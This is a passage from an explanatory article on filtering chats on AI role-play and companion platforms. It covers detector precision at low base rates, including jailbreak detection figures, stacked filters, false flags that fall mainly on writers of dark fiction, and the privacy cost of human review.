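|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Ten times fewer errors | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% |
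| CompanionGuard, synthetic test | 74% | 27% | 739 | about 270,000 | 0.3% |

In Hu and colleagues' test, 95.9% of the detector's flags were correct. The figure falls to 3.2% on this platform only because jailbreaks make up 0.1% of its conversations, compared with 42% of the test set.

The share of violations on role-play platforms is unknown. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* reports a harassment rate of 0.88% in production traffic. At that rate, 46% of the flags raised by the filter in the invented example would be correct.

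Errors add up over a chat, so even the 1% error rate per chat in the invented example is hard to achieve. A filter that checks 50 replies in each chat would need an error rate of about 0.02% per reply.

A second filter can remove most of the false flags. If a different filter with the same error rates rereads all 10,940 flagged conversations in the example, about 902 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so 90% are correct. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake horror for real threats, the second would repeat the first's errors.

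### Dark fiction, privacy and human review

False flags would fall mostly on people who write dark fiction. Suppose dark stories make up 5% of the innocent conversations in the example and attract 80% of the false flags. About 16% of dark stories would be flagged (8,000 of some 50,000), compared with 0.2% of other innocent chats. The platform could still truthfully report an overall false positive rate of 1%.

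A platform should measure errors separately for horror, war stories, abusive relationships in fiction and scenes about self-harm. Self-harm scenes are especially difficult because the user may be writing about a character or about themselves, and the right response depends on which. Reading the whole chat may make this clear, for instance if the user earlier mentioned the same events as part of their own day.

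Human reviewers could correct many of the filter's mistakes, but at five minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the example would take about 910 hours to review. Reviewers would spend over 90% of that time reading innocent people's chats, which on these platforms may include sexual fantasies, health problems and confessions the user has never made to another person. Showing reviewers only the flagged reply would protect privacy better, but they would then lack the same context that a message-level filter lacks.

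Automatic filtering exposes less, since the service already has to process the whole chat to produce a reply. The added risk comes from what the service stores afterwards. At the error rates in the example, if it kept a risk rating for every flagged account, most of those ratings would belong to people who had broken no rule. A platform can limit the damage by deleting ratings after a short time and by using an unreviewed flag only to replace a single reply.
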